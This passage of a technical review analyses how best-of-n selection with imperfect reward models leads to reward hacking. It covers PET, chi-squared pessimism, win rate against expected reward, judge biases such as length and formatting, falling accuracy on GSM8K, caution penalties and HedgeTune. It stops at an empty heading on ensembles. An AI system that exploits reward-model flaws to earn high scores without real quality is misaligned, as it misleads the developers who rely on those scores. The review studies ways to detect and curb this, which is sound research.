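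Xu and colleagues present the lack of a KL penalty as an advantage because it removes a term from the bound. That term is the rival policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, divided by √N, where N is the number of labelled pairs. For a best-of-64 rival and 100,000 pairs, the term is about 0.01 if the reference policy is also the base policy, so removing it barely tightens the bound.

A weaker guarantee holds without the disputed step. With enough data, PET's reward model must be accurate on the labelled pairs, so its policy does well if the data cover both the answers it picks and those the rival policy picks. But an ordinary reward model has the same guarantee, and PET was meant to help with answers that the data don't cover.

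### Best-of-n judged by expected reward

Other theorems concern how well best-of-n can do with a given ordinary, imperfect reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure performance by expected true reward, and the reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over the base policy's answers. Coverage in their paper is a property of the base policy instead of the preference data. It is good if the base policy gives reasonable probability to the answers a strong rival policy would write.

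They first prove a limit on every method that works by sampling answers and scoring them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, some problems force a loss of roughly ε compared with the rival. Best-of-n can't always reach this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its guaranteed loss is

1/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the 1/n term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain an excellent answer, while the ε√n term rises because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. For instance, if the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and scores every other answer correctly, ε = 0.01. If nothing outscores the overrated answer, best-of-n returns it 0.6% of the time at n = 64 and 63% of the time at n = 10,000.

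The best compromise value of n leaves a loss of about ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there are problems on which best-of-n does no better than this. At ε = 0.001, the loss is about 0.01, compared with a limit of about 0.001. The gap arises because n controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by a weight,

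w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/τ),

where τ sets the degree of caution and λ is the cutoff that makes the weights average 1. These weights maximise the expected score minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which, like the KL divergence, measures distance from the base policy but grows much faster when an answer's probability is multiplied many times over. If the four answers about the Moon's phases make up the whole base policy in equal shares, then τ = 1 gives λ = −0.13. The method returns the overrated answer D 51% of the time, A 33%, B 16% and C never. Average true quality is about 5.0, compared with 2 for best-of-n and 4.5 for a random pick.

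To sample from these weights, the system draws candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The method never multiplies an answer's probability by more than about 1/τ, however many candidates it draws. Its guarantee therefore doesn't worsen as n grows, and with the right τ it matches the limit on all methods. Choosing that τ requires knowing both the reward model's error and the coverage, which developers generally don't know. True quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

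Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and drawing 8,192 candidates per question. On grade-school mathematics, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n scored 5.6% below the base policy's accuracy and the cautious method scored 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because τ was set to its best value for each case while n stayed at 8,192. The small differences fit the theory, because best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

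### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing both measures. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer has a higher true reward than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half. They judge the reward model by its pairwise error e, which is how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two random base-policy answers is better.

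On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that sample and score. It is still open to reward hacking when n is too large. One part of the proof gives a simple minimum for the win rate. By the reward model's own scores, best-of-n beats a fresh draw n/(n + 1) of the time. Selection multiplies no answer's probability by more than n, so this figure can overstate the true win rate by at most n·e, and the true win rate is at least

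n/(n + 1) − n·e.

With e = 0.1%, this minimum peaks at 94% near n = 31 and falls to 49% at n = 512. If the reward model misorders one pair in five, the minimum is below 50% at every n, so it doesn't guarantee that selection beats chance.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that avoids the decline. It picks at random from the top 1/M of the candidates by score instead of returning the top one. With M = 64 and 6,400 candidates, it picks one of the 100 highest-scoring. Drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection more extreme. The method is simpler than the chi-squared one, but developers still have to choose M.

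They prove that the chi-squared method's win rate can be worse than their method's by an arbitrarily large factor. One likely reason is that its weights depend on the sizes of the scores, while win rate depends only on their order. Xu and colleagues also tried the chi-squared method and found a low win rate, but they left it out of their comparison because they were limited to 64 candidates and thought this probably understated its performance.

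### Why the verdicts differ

Unlike expected reward, win rate doesn't depend on how bad a losing answer is. In another invented example, 99.9% of the base policy's answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The remaining 0.1% have a true quality of −10, but the reward model ranks them above all the others. It misorders only 0.2% of random pairs.

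| n | Win rate against the base policy | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 88.2% | 0.80 |
| 32 | 93.9% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 92.4% | 0.30 |
| 512 | 59.8% | −3.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.7% | −9.8 |

The best n is about 32 for win rate but about 8 for average quality. At n = 64, the system wins 92% of comparisons, yet its answers are worse on average than unselected ones. Setting the disasters' quality to −1,000 would not change the win rates. Sriraman and Block prove in general that a tiny pairwise error is compatible with an arbitrarily large loss of expected reward.

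The error measures differ in a similar way. Doubling every score leaves the ranking intact, so the pairwise error doesn't change, but the squared error may become large. If half of the answers are almost equally good, small random errors can change their order enough to make the pairwise error at least 6%, even though the squared error is negligible. A reward model can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and the two papers' theorems don't contradict each other. The theorems agree when every answer is simply right or wrong, because the two measures are then the same.

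A reward model can therefore have a high win rate at a well-chosen n and still have no robustness to reward hacking. The same reward model in the table wins 94% of comparisons at n = 32 and loses almost all of them at n = 4,096. With M = 64, the variant that picks from the top 1/M would hold the win rate at about 93% however many candidates it drew. But it does this by limiting how hard the system selects. The disastrous answers keep their top scores, so raising M would bring the decline back.

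Sriraman and Block extend their guarantee to opponents other than the base policy, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of writing an answer to the base policy's. PET's win rates on summaries were measured against human-written ones. People write summaries that a model with 1 billion parameters would almost never produce, so L could be enormous, and the guarantee would then give no information about those win rates.

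## Win rates for best-of-n selection

PET's theorem is too loose to predict how well the method works, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used best-of-n to pick summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model compared each pick with a human-written summary. Replacing the ordinary reward model with PET's raised the win rate at n = 64 from 32.0% to 39.2%.

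### PET on Reddit summaries

The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries by their authors. For each test post, the base policy wrote n summaries and the reward model picked one. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available language model with 32 billion parameters, then compared the pick with the author's summary. The win rate is the share of posts for which it preferred the pick.

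| n | Ordinary reward model | PET's reward model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% | 9.8 |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% | 7.2 |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% | 2.6 |

The supervised fine-tuned model, with no selection, won 25.6% of its comparisons. At n = 64, ordinary best-of-n raised this win rate by 6.4 percentage points, and PET raised it by 13.6.

The original table's caption labels these figures as results on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews that Xu and colleagues used for a second task. This looks like a mistake, because their comparison with other methods lists the same 32.0% under summarisation. On IMDB, they measured how likely the policy's reviews were to be positive, without comparing them to human-written ones, and ordinary best-of-n scored 90.7%.

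All the win rates are below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the human summary, which is unsurprising for a policy with 1 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues did not compare PET's picks directly with the ordinary reward model's. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their win rates against human summaries, 39.2% and 32.0%, gives a predicted 58% win rate for PET, but this could easily be wrong by several points. When Xu and colleagues directly compared policies trained by reinforcement learning, two with nearly equal win rates against human summaries, 40.8% and 40.2%, split 57 to 43 against each other.

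### No reward hacking to prevent

Reward hacking would make the win rate fall as n grows. The ordinary reward model's win rate rises from 28.4% to 34.2%, so PET had no decline to prevent over this range. Selection at n = 128 is still mild, with a KL divergence of at most 3.9 nats, and a decline might begin at some larger n. The table suggests that PET's reward model ranks candidates better than the ordinary one, at least by this judge's standards.

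If PET worked mainly by preventing reward hacking, its advantage should grow with n, because larger batches contain more overrated answers. In the table, its advantage shrinks as n increases, though this could be due to chance.

PET's own win rate stays between 36.6% and 39.2%. One possible reason is that the top scores bunch together, as described earlier, which may make it hard to pick the best of several strong candidates with the reward model. Drawing more of them would then add little. Selection with PET's reward model may also already achieve most of the gain possible with this base policy by n = 16.

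Each figure in the PET column comes from a different reward model, however, because Xu and colleagues tested each model at the n used to fine-tune it. A test of robustness would use the model fine-tuned at n = 64 to select from 256, 1,024 and 4,096 candidates. It would also need to test the ordinary reward model on the same batches, since PET can only show an advantage in robustness where the ordinary model starts to fail.

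The flat win rate could still be useful in practice. PET at n = 16 scored 4 points higher than the ordinary reward model at n = 128, with an eighth as many summaries per post. If that result held up, developers could recover the cost of fine-tuning fairly quickly. But the 4-point difference could be chance, given how much test data Xu and colleagues seem to have used.

### How much of the gap could be chance

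Xu and colleagues give no error bars for the best-of-n results and don't state how many posts the judge saw. The number appears to be 500, because all 16 win rates against human summaries in their summarisation experiments are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 posts. With several thousand posts, about half of the figures would end in an odd digit, and the chance of all 16 ending in an even digit would be about 1 in 65,000. However, one figure from the direct comparisons between policies, 50.1%, doesn't fit a sample of 500.

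With 500 posts, the standard error of a win rate p is √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 2.1 points here. If the two reward models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about 3 points.

| n | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Chance of a gap this large with no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 64 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2% |
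| 128 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 39% |

Only the gaps at n = 16 and n = 64 clearly exceed the noise. The evidence for the gap at n = 64 is weaker than it looks, because the experiment made four comparisons and any of them could have shown a large gap by chance. A strict correction for this raises the p-value at n = 64 from 2% to 8%.

However, the independence assumption probably overstates the noise. Both reward models selected summaries for the same posts, and some human summaries are easy to beat whichever candidate is selected. If the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.4, the gap at n = 32 would also pass the usual two-standard-error threshold, but the gap at n = 128 would pass only with a correlation above 0.8. Calculating the actual correlation would require the judge's verdicts on individual posts.

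PET is ahead in all four comparisons, by an average of 6 points. The standard error of that average is between 1.5 points, if the four results are independent, and 3 points, if they are perfectly correlated. So PET probably improved selection on these posts, but the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much.

None of these figures account for variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues repeated several other methods with a second random seed, and the win rate of one that trains the policy directly on preference pairs changed from 38.8% to 36.2%. They did not repeat the best-of-n comparison, so it is unknown how much PET's figures would change if fine-tuning were repeated.

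### Length, the judge's prompt and extra training

Length is the most obvious thing to check. The ordinary reward model favoured long answers and PET's mostly didn't, so their picks probably differed in length, and length often influences judges.

An earlier paper on the same dataset, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a large effect. It compared several policies' summaries with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, using human judges and two versions of a GPT-4 prompt. The second version also asked which summary was more concise, because GPT-4 with the plain prompt chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

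| Policy | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on preference pairs | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised only | 27% | 32% | 43% |

Adding a few words to GPT-4's prompt raised the first policy's win rate by 7 points, as much as PET's main reported gain, and changed its result from a loss to a win. GPT-4 agreed with people on individual comparisons about as often as people agreed with one another, yet its win rates still had errors of this size.

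Summary length could have biased PET's reported lead in either direction. If Qwen scores long summaries higher, as GPT-4 does, it gave the ordinary reward model's picks an unfair advantage, and PET's real lead is larger than reported. If Qwen scores long summaries lower, PET may have gained mostly by picking shorter ones, and a simple length correction might do as well. One candidate is the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026), which fits a small model to the relation between length and score, then uses that relation to separate length from the reward. With best-of-n, the corrected reward model had a higher length-adjusted win rate and picked less wordy answers.

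Xu and colleagues could easily have added several checks to their evaluation. They took their training setup for the supervised model and the ordinary reward model from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which randomised the order in which the judge saw the summaries and plotted win rates by length. They mention neither step in describing their own evaluation. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a cruder rule, counting any TL;DR summary longer than 48 words as a loss. A second judge from another model family, or a few hundred human judgments, would show whether the gain depends on using Qwen as the judge.

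The experiment also lacks a control for extra training. PET's reward model made another pass through the labelled pairs while learning from the responses it selected, and the ordinary reward model did not. The extra pass could explain some of the gain, though probably not much, because the learning rate was tiny. Running the same fine-tuning with only the preference loss would measure the effect of the extra pass.

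### Adversarial Preference Optimization

An older method with a similar objective does have this control. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, trains a policy and a reward model in turns. The policy learns to write answers that score highly, and the reward model learns to score a set of "golden" answers above the policy's. In PET's notation, the objective is

min over r, max over π: V_r(π) − V_r(golden answers),

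with two limits. The reward model must still predict the labelled preferences, and the policy must stay close to the reference policy. PET's objective is nearly the same, with the reference policy's answers in place of the golden ones.

APO trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of this difference in scores. It pairs golden answers with sampled answers, labels the golden one as preferred, and adds the human-labelled pairs with a separate weight. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart less strongly as the golden answer's lead grows, whereas PET pushes the winner's score down equally strongly whatever its lead.

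The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 wrote most of the golden answers for 20,000 of them, because human writers would have cost too much. The team used stock refusals for about 5,000 harmful prompts that GPT-4's provider blocked. The reward models had 7 billion parameters. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher, and calibration error is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

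| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Extra training without golden and sampled answers | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| APO, first round | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, third round | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO with the plain difference in scores | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| APO without the human-labelled pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |

Extra training alone accounts for only about half a point of the 3.7-point gain in the first round. This is good evidence that the added pairs helped, but weaker evidence that adversarial training did. The golden answers gave the reward model new information about what GPT-4 would write. The sampled answers in that round came from a policy that had not yet trained against any reward model, so the reward model had no adversary to adapt to. The two later rounds did have an adversary, but together they added less than a point, and the test set is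 small enough that each of these gains could be due to chance. Pairing the same golden answers with a fixed set of weak answers in every round would separate the effect of the golden answers from that of adversarial training.

The bottom two rows are more relevant to PET. Without human-labelled pairs, accuracy fell to 56.6%, in line with the earlier argument that PET can learn about quality only from its labelled pairs. Using the plain difference in scores, as PET does, removed nearly all of the gain. The comparison isn't exact, since PET lowers the scores of the responses it picks and APO lowers those of ordinary samples. Still, it would be worth trying PET with a loss that eases off as the score difference changes.

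A more accurate reward model helped APO's version of best-of-n very little. The team drew four answers for each of 66,000 other prompts and fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring ones. They then compared the new policy with the starting policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Reward model used for picking | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
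| Ordinary | 35.8% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| APO | 36.4% | 21.4% | 42.2% |

Counting a tie as half a win gives win rates of 57.4% and 57.5%, a negligible improvement. APO helped more with two other training methods, which learn from the ranking of the four samples instead of only the best one. Their win rates, counted the same way, rose from 76.3% to 80.1% and from 77.0% to 79.7%.

Picking the best of four leaves little room for any reward model to show an advantage. APO's training data may also suit the task poorly, because they teach the reward model to tell GPT-4's answers from a small policy's, while best-of-4 requires it to rank four answers from the same small policy. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on pairs generally overstates how well a reward model picks from a list. A 34-billion-parameter model ordered 77% of helpfulness pairs correctly but put the best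 answer above all the alternatives in its list only 60% of the time.

APO's lead over ordinary training widened over three rounds of the best-of-4 procedure. Two reward models trained on more data scored the policies instead of people, and both had learned from the same preference dataset as the reward models under test. Any bias in that dataset could therefore raise a policy's scores from both sets of reward models without improving its responses.

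### Biases that judges and reward models share

Some flaws in a judge threaten a comparison like PET's more than others. Random inconsistency mostly makes real differences harder to detect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models made the same pairwise comparison 50 times for each question, and their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. If a judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, true win rates of 30% and 40% appear as 34% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The standard errors calculated above already include this kind of noise. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for putting systems in the correct order.

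A bias towards whichever answer comes first is more serious, partly because repeating the test doesn't reveal it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models and found that models giving the same verdict on every repeat often had severe position bias. If Qwen always saw the human summary first and favoured that position, this could have lowered every win rate in PET's table. But it would have affected both reward models, so it can't easily explain why one beat the other.

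A judge can also favour responses from related models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) statistically analyses a chatbot benchmark and shows that GPT-4 favours models from its own provider, a bias that more comparisons would not remove. In PET's experiment, the same Pythia model wrote every candidate, so this bias should not favour one reward model's selections over another's.

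A bias can create a false gap only if it concerns a feature that differs between the two sets of picks. Length is one such feature, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known faults of both language-model judges and reward models. Formatting is another. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 200 pairs of answers for each of several features, identical except that one answer in each pair lacked the feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

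| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | FsfairX reward model | OffsetBias reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Lists | 76% | 69% | 84% |
| Links | 87% | 65% | 62% |
| Exclamation marks | 81% | 29% | 38% |
| Emojis | 87% | 15% | 28% |

FsfairX is a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, and OffsetBias is a version that other researchers fine-tuned to remove several known biases. GPT-4 and both reward models favour bold text, lists and links, but they differ on emojis and exclamation marks. The fine-tuning reduced the preference for bold text. It also strengthened the preference for lists, a change that a check of only the targeted biases would have missed.

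People share some of these preferences, but more weakly. Among conversations that users of a public chatbot site judged, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. Among comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Bold text can make an answer easier to read, so some of this preference may be reasonable. But Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred the answer with better content, then switched to the weaker one after they added formatting to it.

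They next tested whether best-of-n exploits such biases. They trained four reward models, three of them on data with a small number of extra pairs in which the formatted answer always won. Each was then used to pick from up to 256 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With all four, including the one trained without extra pairs, formatted picks became more common as n grew. With the reward model trained on both kinds of extra pair, the share of picks with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

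As a rough estimate of the effect on a judged win rate, suppose the opponent's answers have the same content but no bold text, and the judge prefers bold text 90% of the time. Adding bold text to another 9.1% of the picks raises the win rate by 0.091 × 40, or about 3.6 points, without improving any answer's content. That is half of PET's headline gain. Short Reddit summaries rarely contain bold text, so this bias probably didn't affect PET's result, but length could have had a similar effect.

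Shared biases can also hide an improvement. If adversarial training removed a reward model's bias towards bold text, a judge with the same bias would prefer the reward model's picks less often, and the win rate would fall even though the model had improved. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) states that using biased judges as reward models makes reward hacking more likely.

PET can correct such a bias only if the labelled pairs don't support it, and very few pairs can be enough to support it. When Zhang and colleagues added bold-text pairs amounting to 0.7% of their training data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%.

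If developers know which feature a reward model wrongly favours, they can remove the bias more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. PET may have an advantage over the two-output design because nobody has to name the feature in advance, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches in their experiment.

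Adding a second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this problem on questions with known answers. Judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the judge. The paper recommends checking each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers.

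## Tests where the correct answer is known

Questions with known answers can be scored without a judge. If the answer to a word problem is 106, a short program can check whether best-of-n returned 106 and assign a true reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can then plot accuracy against n. The proxy reward always rises with n, so a fall in accuracy shows reward hacking directly. The test measures quality narrowly, since the program checks only the final answer. It is also demanding for reward models that learned mostly from people's preferences between chat replies.

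### Accuracy that falls as n grows

Yu and colleagues ran such a test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small openly available model from Meta, as the base policy. A reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant picked from up to 512 answers to each question. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks, many not mathematical). Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Two newer reward models of similar size did worse on GSM8K than the OpenAssistant one, and their accuracy also fell as n grew.

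In one GSM8K question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Raymond therefore does 100 pounds more than David. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 has numbered steps, but it halves David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and gets a difference of 50.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' remedy, caution, changes the selection rule but not the reward model. It reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which gives a system extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. With caution, bad predictions count against an answer.

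1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing a prompt and answer. The main experiments used the tenth layer.
2. Have the base policy answer training questions. Nobody needs to mark the answers as right or wrong.
3. Train a second, simpler network to predict the reward model's activations on these answers.
4. When selecting, compare the predicted activations with the real ones for each candidate. The error is usually small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
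5. Subtract the error from the reward model's score and return the candidate with the highest result.

The score is therefore

r_caution(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T stands for the real activations, P for the predicted ones, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues first put the scores and the errors on the same scale. In their tests λ acted as a mixing weight, from 0 for the reward model alone to 1 for the penalty alone, and values of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best on GSM8K.

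| Benchmark | Selection rule | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
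| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. Stopping ordinary best-of-n at its best n would have gained 7.8 of those points by avoiding the decline in accuracy at larger n. Caution also raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points, which stopping early can't do.

The choice of prediction target mattered. When the second network had to predict the output of a randomly initialised network, the usual target in curiosity research, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Full-sized predictors matched the activations about twice as closely as lightweight ones, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues argue that a very good predictor also succeeds on unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them.

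### Format errors and limited transfer

The second network trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, and the combined rule worked less well on other benchmarks. The rule cut the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 on GSM8K, but only from 3.0 to 2.3 on MATH-500 and from 15.6 to 7.5 on BigBench-Hard.

On both of those benchmarks, selecting answers by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's score. The penalty alone favors the answer whose activations are easiest to predict, which is in effect the one most like the policy's usual answers to grade-school word problems. It doesn't directly measure whether an answer is correct.

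Formatting may explain part of the decline. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after four hash marks, and the laundry answer omits them. Yu and colleagues found that answers with high scores and large penalties often ignored the required format. They also note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some present it in the wrong form. If the checking program counts those answers as wrong, some of the measured decline reflects formatting instead of reasoning.

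The low scores on the harder benchmarks suggest the same thing. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score well above 1.7%. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) reports 48% to 54% for the same Llama model on MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems, using reward models that grade each step of a solution. The selection methods differ, but 11.5% on MATH-500 is still surprisingly low.

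Favouring answers that ignore a requested format is a real error in a reward model, but a developer could catch such answers with one line of code. Discarding them before selection and running the comparison again would show how much benefit caution adds beyond this filter.

### What the theorem about caution covers

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each answer is a point drawn from a high-dimensional normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates along a few familiar directions. The reward model weights those coordinates correctly but adds a spurious weighted sum of the coordinates along the other, unfamiliar directions. The second network trains only on points with no component in the unfamiliar directions, so its error roughly measures how far an answer extends into them.

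If the spurious part of the score varies s times as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-n obtains 1/√(1 + s²) of the true reward that perfect selection would. At s = 1, this share is 71% for every n. With a suitable λ, caution's shortfall stays below a fixed limit while the best possible reward grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log n), so caution's share approaches 100% as n increases.

Ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving as n grows in this setting, but more slowly. The theorem therefore shows that caution can gain more from a large n, but there is no reward hacking here for caution to prevent. The theorem also assumes idealised training data, whereas in the experiments the second network learned from the policy's own answers, which presumably included a few of the overrated ones it was supposed to flag.

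### How common the declines are

Newer reward models don't always produce a decline. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. With normal input, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each dataset, had a statistically supported fall by n = 256.

One of the four, a 1-billion-parameter Skywork model, was also among the reward models whose GSM8K curves fell in Yu and colleagues' test. The difference could come from the policy, the larger n, or the sampling settings. Yu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, while Gui and colleagues used 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, which probably produced fewer strange answers. Reward hacking therefore seems to depend on the combination of policy and reward model, so a reward model tested with one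 policy may still fail with another.

Changing the reward model's input could also cause a failure. When Tulu-3 8B scored answers to MATH-500 questions without the questions in its input, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. Using the usual chat layout, with a placeholder for the question, reduced the drop to 0.8 points, within the noise. The missing question alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the unfamiliar layout probably contributed.

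Gui and colleagues then examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the Python programming benchmark MBPP+, the top eighth of answers by score were less accurate than the average answer. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others, selecting by score lowered accuracy at every n above 1, and the loss by n = 32 ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

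### The top of the ranking

Whether accuracy falls depends on the answers at the very top of the reward model's ranking. Let Q(u) be the accuracy of answers at percentile u, running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Because selection multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the KL calculation, the accuracy of best-of-n is

accuracy(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In an invented example, the share of correct answers is 40% in the bottom half of the ranking and 80% from the 50th to the 99th percentile, but only 20% in the top 1%.

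| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 64 | 52% |
| 512 | 20% |

The reward model ranks most answers sensibly, and an ordinary test on random pairs would hardly register the faulty top 1%.

How well best-of-n works at large n depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Independent, normally distributed errors only slow the gains. Gui and colleagues show that if very large errors are common enough, extreme scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and best-of-n becomes no more accurate than a random draw. If errors vary most on bad answers, it can do worse than a random draw. In one of their simulations of this last case, average quality fell at large n even though the reward model's ranking accuracy was 83%.

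A curve that rises up to n = 256 could still fall later, because rare faults take effect only at large n. The favourable results on GSM8K and MATH-500 therefore hold only for the range tested.

### Choosing how hard to select

If accuracy peaks at some n, the simplest remedy is to find the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, which could come from known answers or from a better reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates Q(u), and finds the n at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward:

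∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the invented example the solution is n = 5.6, which rounds to 6.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer selection rule that returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). This λ is separate from the one in caution. At λ = 0 the rule picks a candidate at random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The softer rule lets developers draw many candidates without always returning the top one.

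Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Small proxies with 44 million parameters scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen n or λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy ran counter to the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. They then built an artificial case in which the proxy ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse. In that case, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50.

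Their analysis relies on an overly strong theorem, which states that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. Suppose that in the invented example the top 0.01% of answers are 90% accurate, while the rest of the top 1% stay at 20%. As n grows, accuracy climbs to 76%, drops to 24% near n = 450, and recovers to about 90% by n = 50,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version, that the curve has no more turning points than Q. The error matters little in practice if any second rise occurs at a larger n than developers can use, but a solver could in principle return the low point instead of the peak.

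Gui and colleagues tested a similar rule on held-out prompts. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average and, if so, chose the n with the best accuracy. On the other half, they compared that n with n = 32. The six failing combinations gained 9.2 points on average, but the average gain across all 65 combinations was only 0.9 points. A simple measure of ranking accuracy was almost as good as their check on the top scores at predicting where a cap would help.

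### Ensembles of reward models

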